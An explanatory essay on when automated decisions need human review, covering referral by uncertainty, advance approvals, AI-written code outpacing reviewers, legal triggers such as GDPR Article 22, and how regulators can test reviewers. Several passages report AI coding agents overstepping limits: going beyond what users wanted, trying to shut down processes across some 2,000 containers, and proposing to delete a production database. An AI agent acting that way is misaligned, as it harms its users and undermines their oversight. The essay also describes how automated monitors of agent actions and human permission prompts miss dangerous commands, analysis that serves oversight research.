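Many machine-learning models attach a probability to each answer. A 55% probability that a licence should be refused is close to even odds, so an official might decide that case and leave the clear ones to the software.

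Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, describe how this works. They measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* by its entropy, in bits:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and one bit when it gives a probability of 50%. An authority that sets the threshold at 0.72 bits refers every case with a probability between about 20% and 80%.

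Suppose this sends 650 cases to the ten reviewers, and the model gives its decisions on the other 9,350 an average 99% probability of being correct. If the probabilities are accurate, about 94 of those decisions are wrong. The reviewers then receive the other 106 of the day's 200 mistakes, compared with about 13 in a random sample of 650 cases.

No human reviews the 94 mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. There may be more than 94, since Sargeant and colleagues point out that common models such as neural networks can be accurate overall and still give unreliable probabilities. If the model is right in only 98% of the cases where it is 99% sure, it makes 187 confident mistakes.

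The soup company's refusal could easily be one of these, since nine warm days look like a clear case and nothing in the readings shows that the sensor was on a technician's bench. Software that applies a fixed temperature limit doesn't produce a probability, so it cannot refer the case on that basis.

Referral also assumes that people do better than software on the cases that are hard for the software. Sargeant and colleagues consider this assumption often unwarranted. They discuss predictions of whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend, where the official has no more information about the future than the model has. The assumption is more reasonable for an inspector who can call the plant and ask about the sensor.

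The reviewer can decide a referred case without seeing the model's prediction, or can see the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds, because withholding the prediction puts some people through a different and often slower procedure. Groups about whom the model has little data would go through that procedure more often. The same could happen to new companies with short records. It is still uncertain whether the warning leads to better decisions.

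Referral and sampling each partly make up for the other's weaknesses. If the ten reviewers take the 500 least certain cases and a random 150 of the rest, they miss some of the mistakes they would have seen by reviewing only referred cases, but they may learn what the confident decisions look like.

### Approving a class of decisions in advance

A person can also approve many similar decisions at once. For example, the head of the food authority might let software renew any licence if every temperature reading was below the limit and nobody has complained about the plant in the past year. She examines the rule and some past cases, then leaves the individual renewals to the software. This works for fast decisions as well as numerous ones, because she does all her work before the software makes any of them.

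Baum and Laux say that someone who approves a class of decisions judges whether the limits on all future decisions in that class are tight enough, whereas a reviewer judges whether a particular decision was acceptable.

Someone who approves a type of decision in advance will miss cases that meet the stated conditions but not the reason for them. If a temperature sensor sticks at 3°C, its readings will look normal, and the software will renew the licence of a plant whose cold store has failed. The person can also miss the total effect of many small decisions. A broker that approves every order under $10,000 has approved even four million such orders together, unless it also limits the total. Approvals should also have an expiry date, because conditions change.

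Data on software agents suggest that people also tend to approve classes that are too broad. Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. It is not clear whether these are shares of all users or of those who had written a rule, but either way many of the rules restricted very little.

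### When agents write the code

Code review is an old form of prior review. A colleague reads a developer's proposed change before it becomes part of the product. AI agents now write so much code that there are starting to be too few reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer. Ten months later, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI.

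The number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review as before.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

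People reviewed more changes than before, but the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also grown much larger, roughly nine times as many changes a month went unreviewed. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden decline in code quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers did the job well enough, or many of the old human reviews had not caught much. Any damage may also take longer to appear. These measures do not detect security holes, outages or code that nobody will understand in two years.

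The evidence comes from one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools and gave its developers a public target, so the effects were probably larger than elsewhere. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that the tools raised output by about 46%.

The decline in review seems to come from the volume of work rather than from neglect of AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

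Evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, points in a similar direction but is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports a review rate of about 80% for changes without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. *On Autopilot* (2026) reports that most changes made by a human with AI were closed without any explicit review.

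### Permission requests

An agent that can run commands can cause harm before code review, for example by deleting files or restarting servers while it works. Developers therefore often make the agent stop and ask the user for permission.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the company's figures from August 2026 put the share at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and these high rates don't prove that people aren't reading the requests.

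In a test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses another AI model to examine each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

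The automated check would have stopped almost all the dangerous commands that the humans stopped. The humans stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the test when it made the automated check the default for many users. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Some of the decline over a session may also arise because people who click quickly see more requests and so make up more of the later responses. But rare dangers are easy to miss in other kinds of work too, and the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

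In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the automated check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it, the same mistake a person makes by reading an advance approval too broadly. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

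### Which actions merit a stop

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but they evidently read them. A plan is also easier to judge, because the reviewer knows what she wants done but may not know what a particular command does.

Suppose an agent that maintains servers takes 400 actions a day and its engineer has half an hour to review them. If she reviews every action, she has 4.5 seconds for each. If the agent refers only four to her, she has seven and a half minutes for each, enough to find out which other systems depend on the server involved.

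The four should be the ones where her answer matters most. An action merits a stop if it is hard to undo, affects people or systems outside the task, or goes beyond what she asked for. It must also be something that can wait. Anthropic's design broadly follows this logic. The agent can read files and edit code inside its project without a check, since reading changes nothing and developers can restore earlier versions of the code. Commands that could do lasting damage go to the automated check.

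| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who else could it affect? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code in the agent's own project | Yes, from the saved history | Nobody until release | Human review of the finished change |
| Restart one of ten identical servers | Yes | Few people, if the other nine are running | Advance approval, one server at a time |
| Close a network port | Yes, once somebody notices | Any system that uses the port | Advance approval for ports without recent traffic, otherwise a stop |
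| Give itself wider access | Only in part, since it may already have used the access | Potentially the whole company | Stop for approval |
| Delete live data that has no backup | No | Everyone who relies on the data | Stop for approval |

The number of actions matters as well as their type. Anthropic describes a session in which its agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units that each run a program). Stopping one might be routine. An advance approval should therefore limit how many times an hour the agent can use that approval, much as the trading rules limit repeated executions.

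If the engineer doesn't answer, the agent should usually wait, because a delayed server update is seldom as harmful as a mistaken deletion. The exception is an agent defending a system against an intrusion in progress, which may have to close a port at once. The engineer can approve that in advance, provided the agent alerts her and she can reopen the port with one command.

Software or a rule written months earlier usually determines which four of the 400 actions are paused for the engineer's review. If it classifies a dangerous action as routine, she never receives a request to review it. She can find such mistakes only by examining some of the other 396.

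## Which automated decisions should need human review?

Like the server engineer, lawmakers have to choose in advance which decisions a person will examine, and nobody may ever look at the rest. Existing laws use five main triggers to determine when review is required: a significant effect, discretion, a scored impact level, a list of uses, and a complaint. None works well alone, because each tests for only part of what makes a review worthwhile.

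### What each trigger catches and misses

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions with a significant effect. That is a sensible starting point, since few people would pay for a human to review trivial decisions. But the article does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, discusses ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Its rules let software approve an application if the automated checks find nothing, but an official must make every refusal. Human review of an approval would not benefit the visitor, yet Palmiotto concludes that Article 22 covers approvals too, because it does not mention "adverse" effects as the parallel rule for police data does.

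The same trigger misses harm that is spread across many small losses. If a faulty update to customs software adds €40 of duty to each of 50,000 consignments, importers overpay €2 million in total, but perhaps none of them has lost enough to qualify for review.

Germany's test for human review is whether a decision involves discretion. This test covers trivial choices, such as which morning an inspector visits a plant, but misses factual mistakes, such as the one involving the sensor on the technician's bench. Software can also remove an official's discretion before she exercises it. *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (Hofmann, 2021) gives the example of a system that predicts food safety risks. The authority may still be formally free to decide whether to act, but EU law obliges it to take relevant facts into account, and Hofmann argues that this could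 force it to respond to the prediction. The test hardly works outside public law. For example, a marketplace has a choice in almost everything it does to a seller, so nearly all of those decisions would need review.

A score can combine several considerations. Canada's directive covers any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's guide, and then sorts systems by impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire covers the economic interests of "entities" and the sustainability of an ecosystem, so unlike Article 22, it can take river pollution into account.

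However, the score applies to a whole system, not to each decision. In a Level III licensing system, an official has to decide even the easy renewals, while in a Level II system, software may issue a refusal that closes a plant. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance described decisions with little impact as reversible and brief, and those with very high impact as irreversible and perpetual. A single scale like this has no obvious place for a two-hour power cut that kills a patient on a ventilator, because the cut is brief but the death is irreversible.

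The EU AI Act uses a list, so a company can look up whether its system is on it. The list covers some harmless systems because they have a listed purpose, although the Act lets providers argue that some of these do not materially influence decisions. It also leaves out whatever lawmakers did not think of. Palmiotto points out that it does not include software that assigns visa applications to caseworkers. The European Commission considered such software low-risk because an official who receives the wrong case can pass it on. But she can only do that if she notices the mistake, and when software puts a dangerous food plant in the queue for routine renewals, the case looks to her like any other in the queue.

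Under the Digital Services Act, a complaint triggers human review. Complaints direct reviewers to cases in which somebody thinks something went wrong, so the review takes little effort for what it achieves. They also bring in unfounded cases, particularly from large companies that can afford to contest everything. They miss decisions that nobody knows about or that please everyone allowed to complain, and they come too late when a decision does its damage at once. Much depends on who can complain. If an authority accepts complaints only from applicants, a family living next to a chemical store that it wrongly licensed cannot ask for a review.

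### Extending Article 22 to organisations

The simplest reform would replace "data subject" in Article 22 with "person or organisation", but this would do very little on its own. The article covers decisions based on automated "processing", which the GDPR defines as something done to personal data. The change would help the construction firm whose director shares a name with a convicted person, because that file contains personal data. It would not help the soup company, because its temperature readings are not personal data. To cover such cases, lawmakers would also have to change the definition of processing and the scope of the regulation.

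South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* comes close to this. Section 71 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal consequences for "him, her or it" or substantially affect them. The "it" includes companies, because the Act counts information about an identifiable company as personal information. If a bank refuses a South African company credit because of an automated credit score, the company can therefore invoke section 71, as OQ did with Article 22 in Germany.

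Section 71 is narrower than the extended Article 22 would be. It applies only if the software processed the information in order to profile the company, for example its creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. A customs program that classifies lamps doesn't profile the importer, so the section probably doesn't apply to it. The restriction also doesn't apply if the decision concerns a contract and gives the company what it asked for, which removes many of the pointless reviews of approvals. If a bank refuses a company's request, it can still rely on software as long as it lets the company make representations and gives it enough information about the underlying logic to do so. The section does not expressly require a human to read those representations.

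*Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025) finds that section 71 of POPIA leaves the same loophole for nominal reviews as Article 22 of the GDPR. It recommends an explicit right to an explanation and independent audits.

If the EU made all the necessary changes, companies would in principle gain a right against automated refusals of credit and licences, exclusions from tenders and suspensions of accounts. In many cases they would get only review on request, because authorities could rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, and firms on the exceptions for contract and consent. A marketplace might put the seller's consent in its standard terms. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but it is unclear how a court would apply that to a company with no other way to reach its customers.

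The burden would depend on how often companies asked for a review. If importers had requested one for 1% of the 3.6 million automated decisions at Finnish Customs in 2022, and each review had taken half an hour, officials would have needed 18,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. A quick look at every decision would have taken about 180 staff. The 1% is a guess, and probably a high one, since most importers got what they had claimed.

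It also matters whether the extended rule would be a prohibition or a right that somebody has to claim. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, note that this choice has far-reaching consequences for the companies and authorities that use automated decision systems. The CJEU has since interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition. If that prohibition also covered decisions about companies, every wholesaler whose software sets credit limits for shops would need an exception even before any shop complained.

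Read literally, the extended article would have some absurd results. Each of Knight Capital's millions of unintended trades bound another party, usually a company, to a contract. The article would let any of those parties ask for human intervention in a trade it regretted, as long as the trade affected it significantly. Lawmakers could exclude trading, but they would then have to find every other market in which software makes contracts with software.

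### Harm without an addressee

The extended article would still not protect the patient on a ventilator. The power cut affects her, but Article 22 protects people who are "subject to" a decision, and the decision was to disconnect a feeder line. If a court requires the decision to be addressed to her, she has no right. If it accepts anyone the decision seriously affects, thousands of residents have a right they can't use, because the software acts within seconds and the utility can't leave one flat connected just because its occupant objects.

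Polluted water is a harder case still. Suppose that software controls how much disinfectant a treatment works adds to the supply. A faulty sensor overstates the disinfectant level, so the software reduces the dose, and some of the 30,000 people who drink the water fall ill four days later. They do not know that software made a decision. By the time they find out, contesting the operator's maintenance budget would be more useful than contesting the dose. A right that people must claim for themselves cannot protect them, whatever term replaces "data subject". They need the operator to have a duty to the public to set a minimum dose that the software cannot go below and to have a person respond to odd readings.

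### Earlier steps that shape the outcome

All these rules assume that someone or something decides at a particular moment, but often no single moment determines the outcome. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality. Officials examined those rated high-risk more closely. When campaigners challenged the system, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

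The SCHUFA judgment is a useful guide when an automated step before the final decision proves decisive. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as covering such steps even if the person responsible has the power to decide differently. On that reading, an organisation can comply with the AI Act's rules on oversight and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. But a risk rating that only affects how closely an official examines each case may not be decisive in any of them.

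Palmiotto wants the law to depend on exactly what the software does, not only on whether it makes an "automated decision". She distinguishes software that assigns cases, software that flags suspects, and software that generates evidence. Flagging can do serious damage before anyone makes a decision. Another Home Office system screened for sham marriages, and couples it flagged could face interviews, house visits and a delay of up to 70 days.

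Companies can be harmed in the same way. Suppose customs software flags a container of strawberries for inspection. An official opens it four days later, finds nothing wrong and releases it. A human made the final decision, in the importer's favour, but the fruit has rotted. Of the five triggers, only a complaint could lead to a review of the flag, and only if the importer can complain about the inspection before it happens.

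This gap may be large. Hofmann wrote in 2021 that public authorities most often used automation to choose what to investigate and to carry out the investigation, and that the results could determine later decisions. He also compared such software to a rule, because its criteria apply to every later case. One badly chosen criterion for flagging containers can do more harm than many careless rulings on individual shipments, and an official who reviews one container at a time is unlikely to notice the flawed criterion.

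This proposal is hard to limit, since the order of messages in an inbox also shapes outcomes. A workable limit would be to treat an earlier step as a decision only if it causes delay, cost or loss by itself, or if nobody is likely to revisit it later. The strawberries meet the first condition, and the dangerous plant in the routine queue meets the second.

### Proposals that do not depend on personal data

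The Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, a House of Lords bill, would attach duties to the use of a system rather than to the data in it. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, a public authority would have to publish a risk assessment and a transparency record before deploying an AI system. It would also have to keep automatic logs and ensure that the people who make final decisions can challenge the system's output. These duties suit a power grid or a waterworks much better than an individual right does. But being able to challenge an output does not require anyone to examine it, so the bill would not by itself produce meaningful review.

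The bill had not reached the House of Commons by January 2026, and Shoosmiths thought it unlikely to progress without government support. The firm describes British policy as selectively lifting rules so that organisations can use AI in new ways. It also notes two problems with any wider duty. Organisations may struggle to explain a system's logic clearly, which could put them off automating at all. A prohibition also encourages them to add a person just to avoid it, so extending its protection to companies could lead to many more nominal reviews.

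The Law Commission has left the scope of any new framework open. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) says it is unsettled whether a public body in England or Wales may lawfully use automation for a particular statutory function. It calls a coherent framework "the most significant current challenge in public law". The project could produce a general law, changes for particular departments or only a guide to good practice. The Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists it among 20 projects under way in April 2026.

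The New Zealand Law Commission uses a wider definition for its review. A "decision" includes actions and omissions, and automation includes scoring, triage and AI agents. Omissions matter because a plant that software ranks as safe may go uninspected for years. The commission stresses that not everything the definition covers should have the same safeguards. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. Its *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) says that New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject.

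The governments automate because software can be faster, cheaper and more consistent, and their main objection is that reviewing every output would remove most of these benefits. This is a good argument against a duty to review every decision, but a much weaker one against a duty that applies only where a person can add something.

### Five questions

The following sequence combines the triggers with the reasons for involving a human, and does not appear in any statute or published proposal. It applies to a type of outcome, such as licence refusals, not a whole system, because refusals may need human review even when renewals made by the same software do not.

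1. How serious is the effect, and on whom? This includes people who are not party to the decision, and small losses from the same cause count together. If even the total is small, the software can decide without individual review.
2. Can anyone undo the harm? An authority can restore a licence in a minute, but it cannot bring back the customers. If somebody will know about the decision and can object before the harm becomes permanent, review on request is usually enough.
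3. Does the rule leave discretion? If it does, a person may have to decide that the usual outcome would be wrong in this case.
4. Could a reviewer know or notice something that the system cannot? She might phone the plant, open the crate or remember last week's power failure. If the answers to this question and the third are both no, she can only repeat the calculation, and the organisation should spend its money on testing.
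5. Is there time? If not, people have to set limits beforehand and supervise the system while it runs.

An automated decision should need human review before it takes effect only if it is serious and hard to undo, a person has something to contribute, and there is time for the review. Even then, the reviewer has to correct enough mistakes to make up for the ones she adds.

The refusal of the soup company's licence meets these conditions if licensing law lets the official act on what she learns. The plant closes on Friday, and a phone call would reveal the truth about the sensor. The authority could instead let the plant stay open for two weeks while the company objects, provided the soup is safe in the meantime. The harm would then not be immediate, so review on request would be enough. It often costs organisations less to change the answer to the second or fifth question than to hire reviewers.

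Some people will want to add a sixth question, about whether the decision amounts to a judgment of a person. Those who think respect for people requires human review will answer differently for a woman who runs the firm alone and makes the soup herself than for a larger company.

### Five decisions

| Decision | Can anyone undo the harm? | What could a reviewer add? | Is there time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
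| Tariff classification | Yes, by repaying the duty | A laboratory analysis | Yes | Review on request |
| Exclusion of a bidder | Not easily once the buyer signs the contract | The bidder's side of the story | Yes, usually days or weeks | Prior review |
| Removal of a seller's listing | The listing yes, the lost sales no | A look at the test certificate | Not if the product is dangerous | Review on request, quickly |
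| Power cut to a district | The cut yes, a death no | Knowledge of who depends on power | No, only seconds | Supervision, with limits set in advance |
| Deletion of a production database | Only with a good backup | Knowledge of who uses the data | Yes | Prior review |

**Tariff classification.** Suppose software classifies an €80,000 shipment of resin under a code with a 6.5% duty when the correct code carries 3%. The importer overpays €2,800 and can claim it back. The law allows only one correct code, but a chemist may have information about the resin that the software lacks, so a review is worth offering. Finnish Customs can go further and involve an official before it departs from a declaration, because such cases are rare.

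The need for human review also depends on the amount of money involved. If the importer brings in 200 such shipments a year, the same mistake costs €560,000, and a person should review the first one. If the wrong code brings a special duty of 60%, a small importer may not be able to afford to pay it before contesting the decision. A finance ministry would worry more about goods to which the software assigns too low a duty. These need random checks because no importer will object.

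**Exclusion of a bidder.** There is a good case for human review before an exclusion takes effect. The construction firm loses the contract for good if the buyer signs with somebody else, buyers often have some discretion over exclusions, and the firm can explain within minutes that its director is not the convicted namesake. A buyer with 80 bids could reasonably rely on objections instead if it excludes the firm at the end, because EU law generally makes it wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a larger contract and signing it. But if it excludes the firm in the first of three rounds, the other bidders will have negotiated for months before the firm can get back in.

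A marketplace should remove a listing first and review the decision afterwards when the product may be dangerous, such as a lamp that might catch fire. If the software only suspects that the photo infringes a trademark, nobody is in danger, so the listing could stay up for a day while somebody checks. Trademark owners would disagree, since a counterfeiter can sell a lot in a day. But a seller who makes most of her money in December would say that no later decision can make up for a week without her main product. Suspending a whole account is more serious than removing a listing. It stops all sales for a firm that sells only through that marketplace, so a person should review the suspension first unless waiting would endanger customers.

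**Power cuts.** For an emergency disconnection, people have to decide in advance which districts go first and for how long. To do this they need a list of patients on ventilators, which is personal health data, although the decision to cut the power uses none. If the utility plans its cuts a day ahead because fuel is short, a person has time to approve each one, which points to prior review.

The objection to human review here is about fairness. An official who can choose which district to cut off may spare the one where the mayor lives. A fixed rotation doesn't favor people with connections, so some people would rather accept its occasional bad results than let an official choose. They might let an official postpone a cut, but only for medical reasons.

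**Deleting a database.** An engineer asks an AI agent to free up storage. The agent finds a production database (one that a live service depends on) that nobody has changed for a month, and proposes to delete it. The agent should stop and ask her first, because there is no hurry and she may know that the accounts department reads the database at the end of every quarter. Asking protects her less if the agent does it often, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests.

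Many engineers would prefer a technical solution. The company could deny the agent permission to delete anything, or keep every deleted database for 30 days. The harm is then reversible during those 30 days, and supervision may be enough if someone will notice the loss in time. The accounts department might not notice until the end of the quarter. The founder of a five-person company might accept that risk for the sake of speed. She is free to do so with her own data, but her customers, whose orders are in the same database, have not agreed to it.

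## How should a duty of human review be written and enforced?

A law can require human review of the right decisions and still achieve little if it expects reviewers to do things they can't. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found this problem in 41 policies: 23 pieces of legislation, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 policies on two particular risk-assessment tools. Some restricted decisions by software alone, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's answer, and some required officials' input to be meaningful.

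All these policies assume that an official can tell when the software is wrong. Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this, and that the policies can therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed system, reassure the public that someone oversees it, and blame that person when it fails.

Green would make the agency justify using the system before it does so. Suppose the food authority wants software to refuse licences, subject to Ingrid's review. The authority would have to show that software is suitable for this decision and that evidence supports the kind of review it plans, for example by testing officials on old files. The public would then examine this evidence, and the authority could not use the system without democratic approval.

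This would stop some bad systems early, but elected bodies have little time to study licensing software. A test before launch also can't show how attentive Ingrid will be after confirming 500 correct refusals in a row. A marketplace has no electorate, so a regulator would have to give approval instead of elected representatives.

Green may also underrate what a poor reviewer can achieve. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that a later audit found 93% of its accusations wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the accusation. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain the whole gap. Still, the people spared a false accusation would not have wanted to wait for a better system of review.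 Green accepts that human oversight can be improved to some extent.

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in fields such as transport and health care, despite significant evidence that automation works well there. Green's burden of proof can accommodate this objection if it applies in both directions. An organisation that shows its reviewers cause more harm than they prevent should be able to stop using them.

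### Naming the reviewer's job

Crootof and colleagues think that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what role that person should have. They list nine possible roles. The person might correct the system's output, take over when it fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected or take responsibility. They might also slow the process down, help people use the system, fill a job that would otherwise be automated, or merely show that something has been done about the risks.

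Each role requires different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains the decision only needs to understand it. A reviewer who is there only to take the blame needs no powers. The soup company mainly needs a reviewer who can correct errors and respond to unusual circumstances, so a law written for companies should name those two purposes.

Naming the role has its own risks. If the law tells Ingrid only to correct factual errors, she may confirm the refusal of a plant whose cold store was warm because it was empty. Legislators may also have chosen vague wording because they could not agree on a purpose. Organisations may misstate the role, for example by claiming that a job they want to preserve exists for safety. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for organisations that describe the role accurately and fines for those that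 don't.

Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the law should expect human overseers to be fallible and build in checks on them, as democracies do with people in power. For Ingrid, this could mean that someone outside her department regularly re-examines a sample of her decisions. An outside auditor who looks at 200 files a year has less reason to hurry than Ingrid and no reason to protect the department's figures. She could notice that Ingrid never opens the maintenance log, even if she is fallible and needs checking herself.

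### The nearest person to blame

In August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The helmsmen could then transfer steering between stations without realising it, and the text showing which station had control was too small for them to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

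The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it.

The concept is persuasive as a warning, but it doesn't settle who was at fault in a particular case. A captain has real authority, and a reviewer who has enough time, information and power but never opens the file deserves some of the blame. Elish also relies on accounts of individual accidents, which can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. Lawmakers can use her idea without deciding who was at fault, by making the organisation liable to the affected party whatever the reviewer did.

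### Who owes the duty, and who can invoke it

The deployer should owe the affected party the duty of review, because the deployer has the file, the staff and the power to change the decision. But the food authority can't give Ingrid the history of a sensor if the software doesn't store it. The provider should therefore owe a separate duty to supply the records, explanations and controls that a reviewer needs. The AI Act divides oversight between providers and deployers in a similar way. If they shared a single duty, each might tell the soup company that the other was responsible, as happened to OQ in the SCHUFA case.

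The provider's duty should cover the uses for which it markets the software. A provider can reasonably object that it can't foresee every use of a general-purpose spreadsheet, but that objection isn't reasonable for a program it sells to licensing authorities. An organisation that builds its own system would owe both duties.

The law should specify the minimum information a reviewer must receive, such as the software's inputs, the rule or main factors behind the result, and the company's objection. A right to see "all relevant information" is not enough, because Ingrid can't ask for a log she doesn't know exists. The law should also give her the authority to make enquiries outside the file.

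The company or person a decision is addressed to should be able to demand a review, and so should anyone else who faces a serious loss from it. Large companies might then object to every decision to gain time. To discourage this, each objector should have to name one fact that the decision got wrong or overlooked, and the organisation should be able to dismiss a repeated request that contains nothing new. This would be better than charging a fee, which would deter small sellers sooner than large companies. An objector who received no proper reasons should not have to name a fact, since she can't know what to dispute.

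Nobody can usefully request a review of a two-hour power cut or a dose of disinfectant. The regulator should be able to require the operator to re-examine a sample of such decisions and the limits it set in advance.

### Deadlines, suspension and notice

A deadline does little if nothing happens when the organisation misses it. The law could make the contested decision lapse in that case, as under the Austrian bill. That would be enough if the decision was a fine, but if it was a refusal to renew a licence, the law would also have to keep the old licence in force.

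Suspending contested decisions until they are reviewed would solve most timing problems and stop a mistaken refusal from closing a plant with safe soup. But if suspension were automatic, a company could sell contaminated soup for another week by filing an objection. The law could make suspension the rule and let the organisation refuse it by recording a specific danger, such as a positive test for salmonella. When the organisation refuses, the review should be faster, because the company bears the whole cost of the delay. A public buyer can get the effect of a suspension by not signing the contract until it has answered the excluded bidder.

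The notice should tell the company that software made or largely determined the decision, which facts and rule it relied on, and how to get a review. Some authorities will worry that detailed reasons help dishonest applicants. A customs office could reasonably withhold the risk criteria it uses to choose containers, but the reviewer would still need to see them. The office has much less reason to hide which commodity code it applied to a shipment and why.

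After the review, the company should learn what the reviewer examined. It can't tell from "We have reviewed your case and confirm our decision" whether Ingrid called the plant. If she writes "I checked the maintenance log, which shows no fault in sensor 14", the company knows what she checked and can dispute the log if it is wrong.

### How could a regulator measure compliance?

A regulator can easily see that an authority appointed and trained a reviewer. But Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the ability to override a system doesn't show in the system's output, and that procedure is a poor substitute for it. Four measures come closer to showing that ability, though all can mislead.

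A low override rate can mean that the software is excellent or that the review is nearly useless. Suppose an authority's reviewers overrode 18 of 10,000 decisions and were right every time. The software may have made 20 mistakes, of which they caught 18, or 200 mistakes, of which they caught the same 18.

A regulator also cannot tell from a higher override rate alone whether a reviewer is doing well. If the software makes 200 mistakes, a reviewer who corrects 180 of them and changes no correct decisions overrides 180 decisions. The reviewer in the earlier calculation, who corrected 80 mistakes but introduced 98 new ones, overrode almost as many, 178.

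Short review times are more informative than long ones. If a reviewer confirms a refusal eight seconds after opening a file with a 12-page inspection report, she hasn't read the report. A long time doesn't show that she has, because a file can stay open during lunch. For the same reason, a legal minimum time would mostly lead reviewers to leave files open longer without reading them. The regulator should look at the shortest confirmations and check whether anything in those files needed reading.

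**Blind second decisions.** Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors when using the AI. An authority could do something similar with its own files by giving 200 decided cases to other officials who see neither the software's answer nor the first official's decision.

Suppose Ingrid's team agreed with the software in 99% of these cases, but the second group agreed in only 88%. If the two groups are equally skilled, the gap suggests that seeing the software's answer changes what officials decide. It doesn't show that their decisions get worse, because the software may have saved Ingrid's team from mistakes. Someone has to investigate the two dozen or so disputed cases to find out.

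**Planted errors.** Suppose the authority puts 40 wrong refusals among Ingrid's files over six months and she catches 12. Her estimated catch rate, *h*, is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%. The standard error of this estimate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.072

A range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate is 16% to 44%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 18% to 45%. At most, the test shows that Ingrid misses more than half of such errors.

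The regulator can use this result to reject a claim that Ingrid catches half of such errors, because at that rate she would catch 12 or fewer out of 40 in only about 0.8% of tests. The authority could still plausibly claim that she catches 40%, because at that rate she would do that badly in about 13% of tests.

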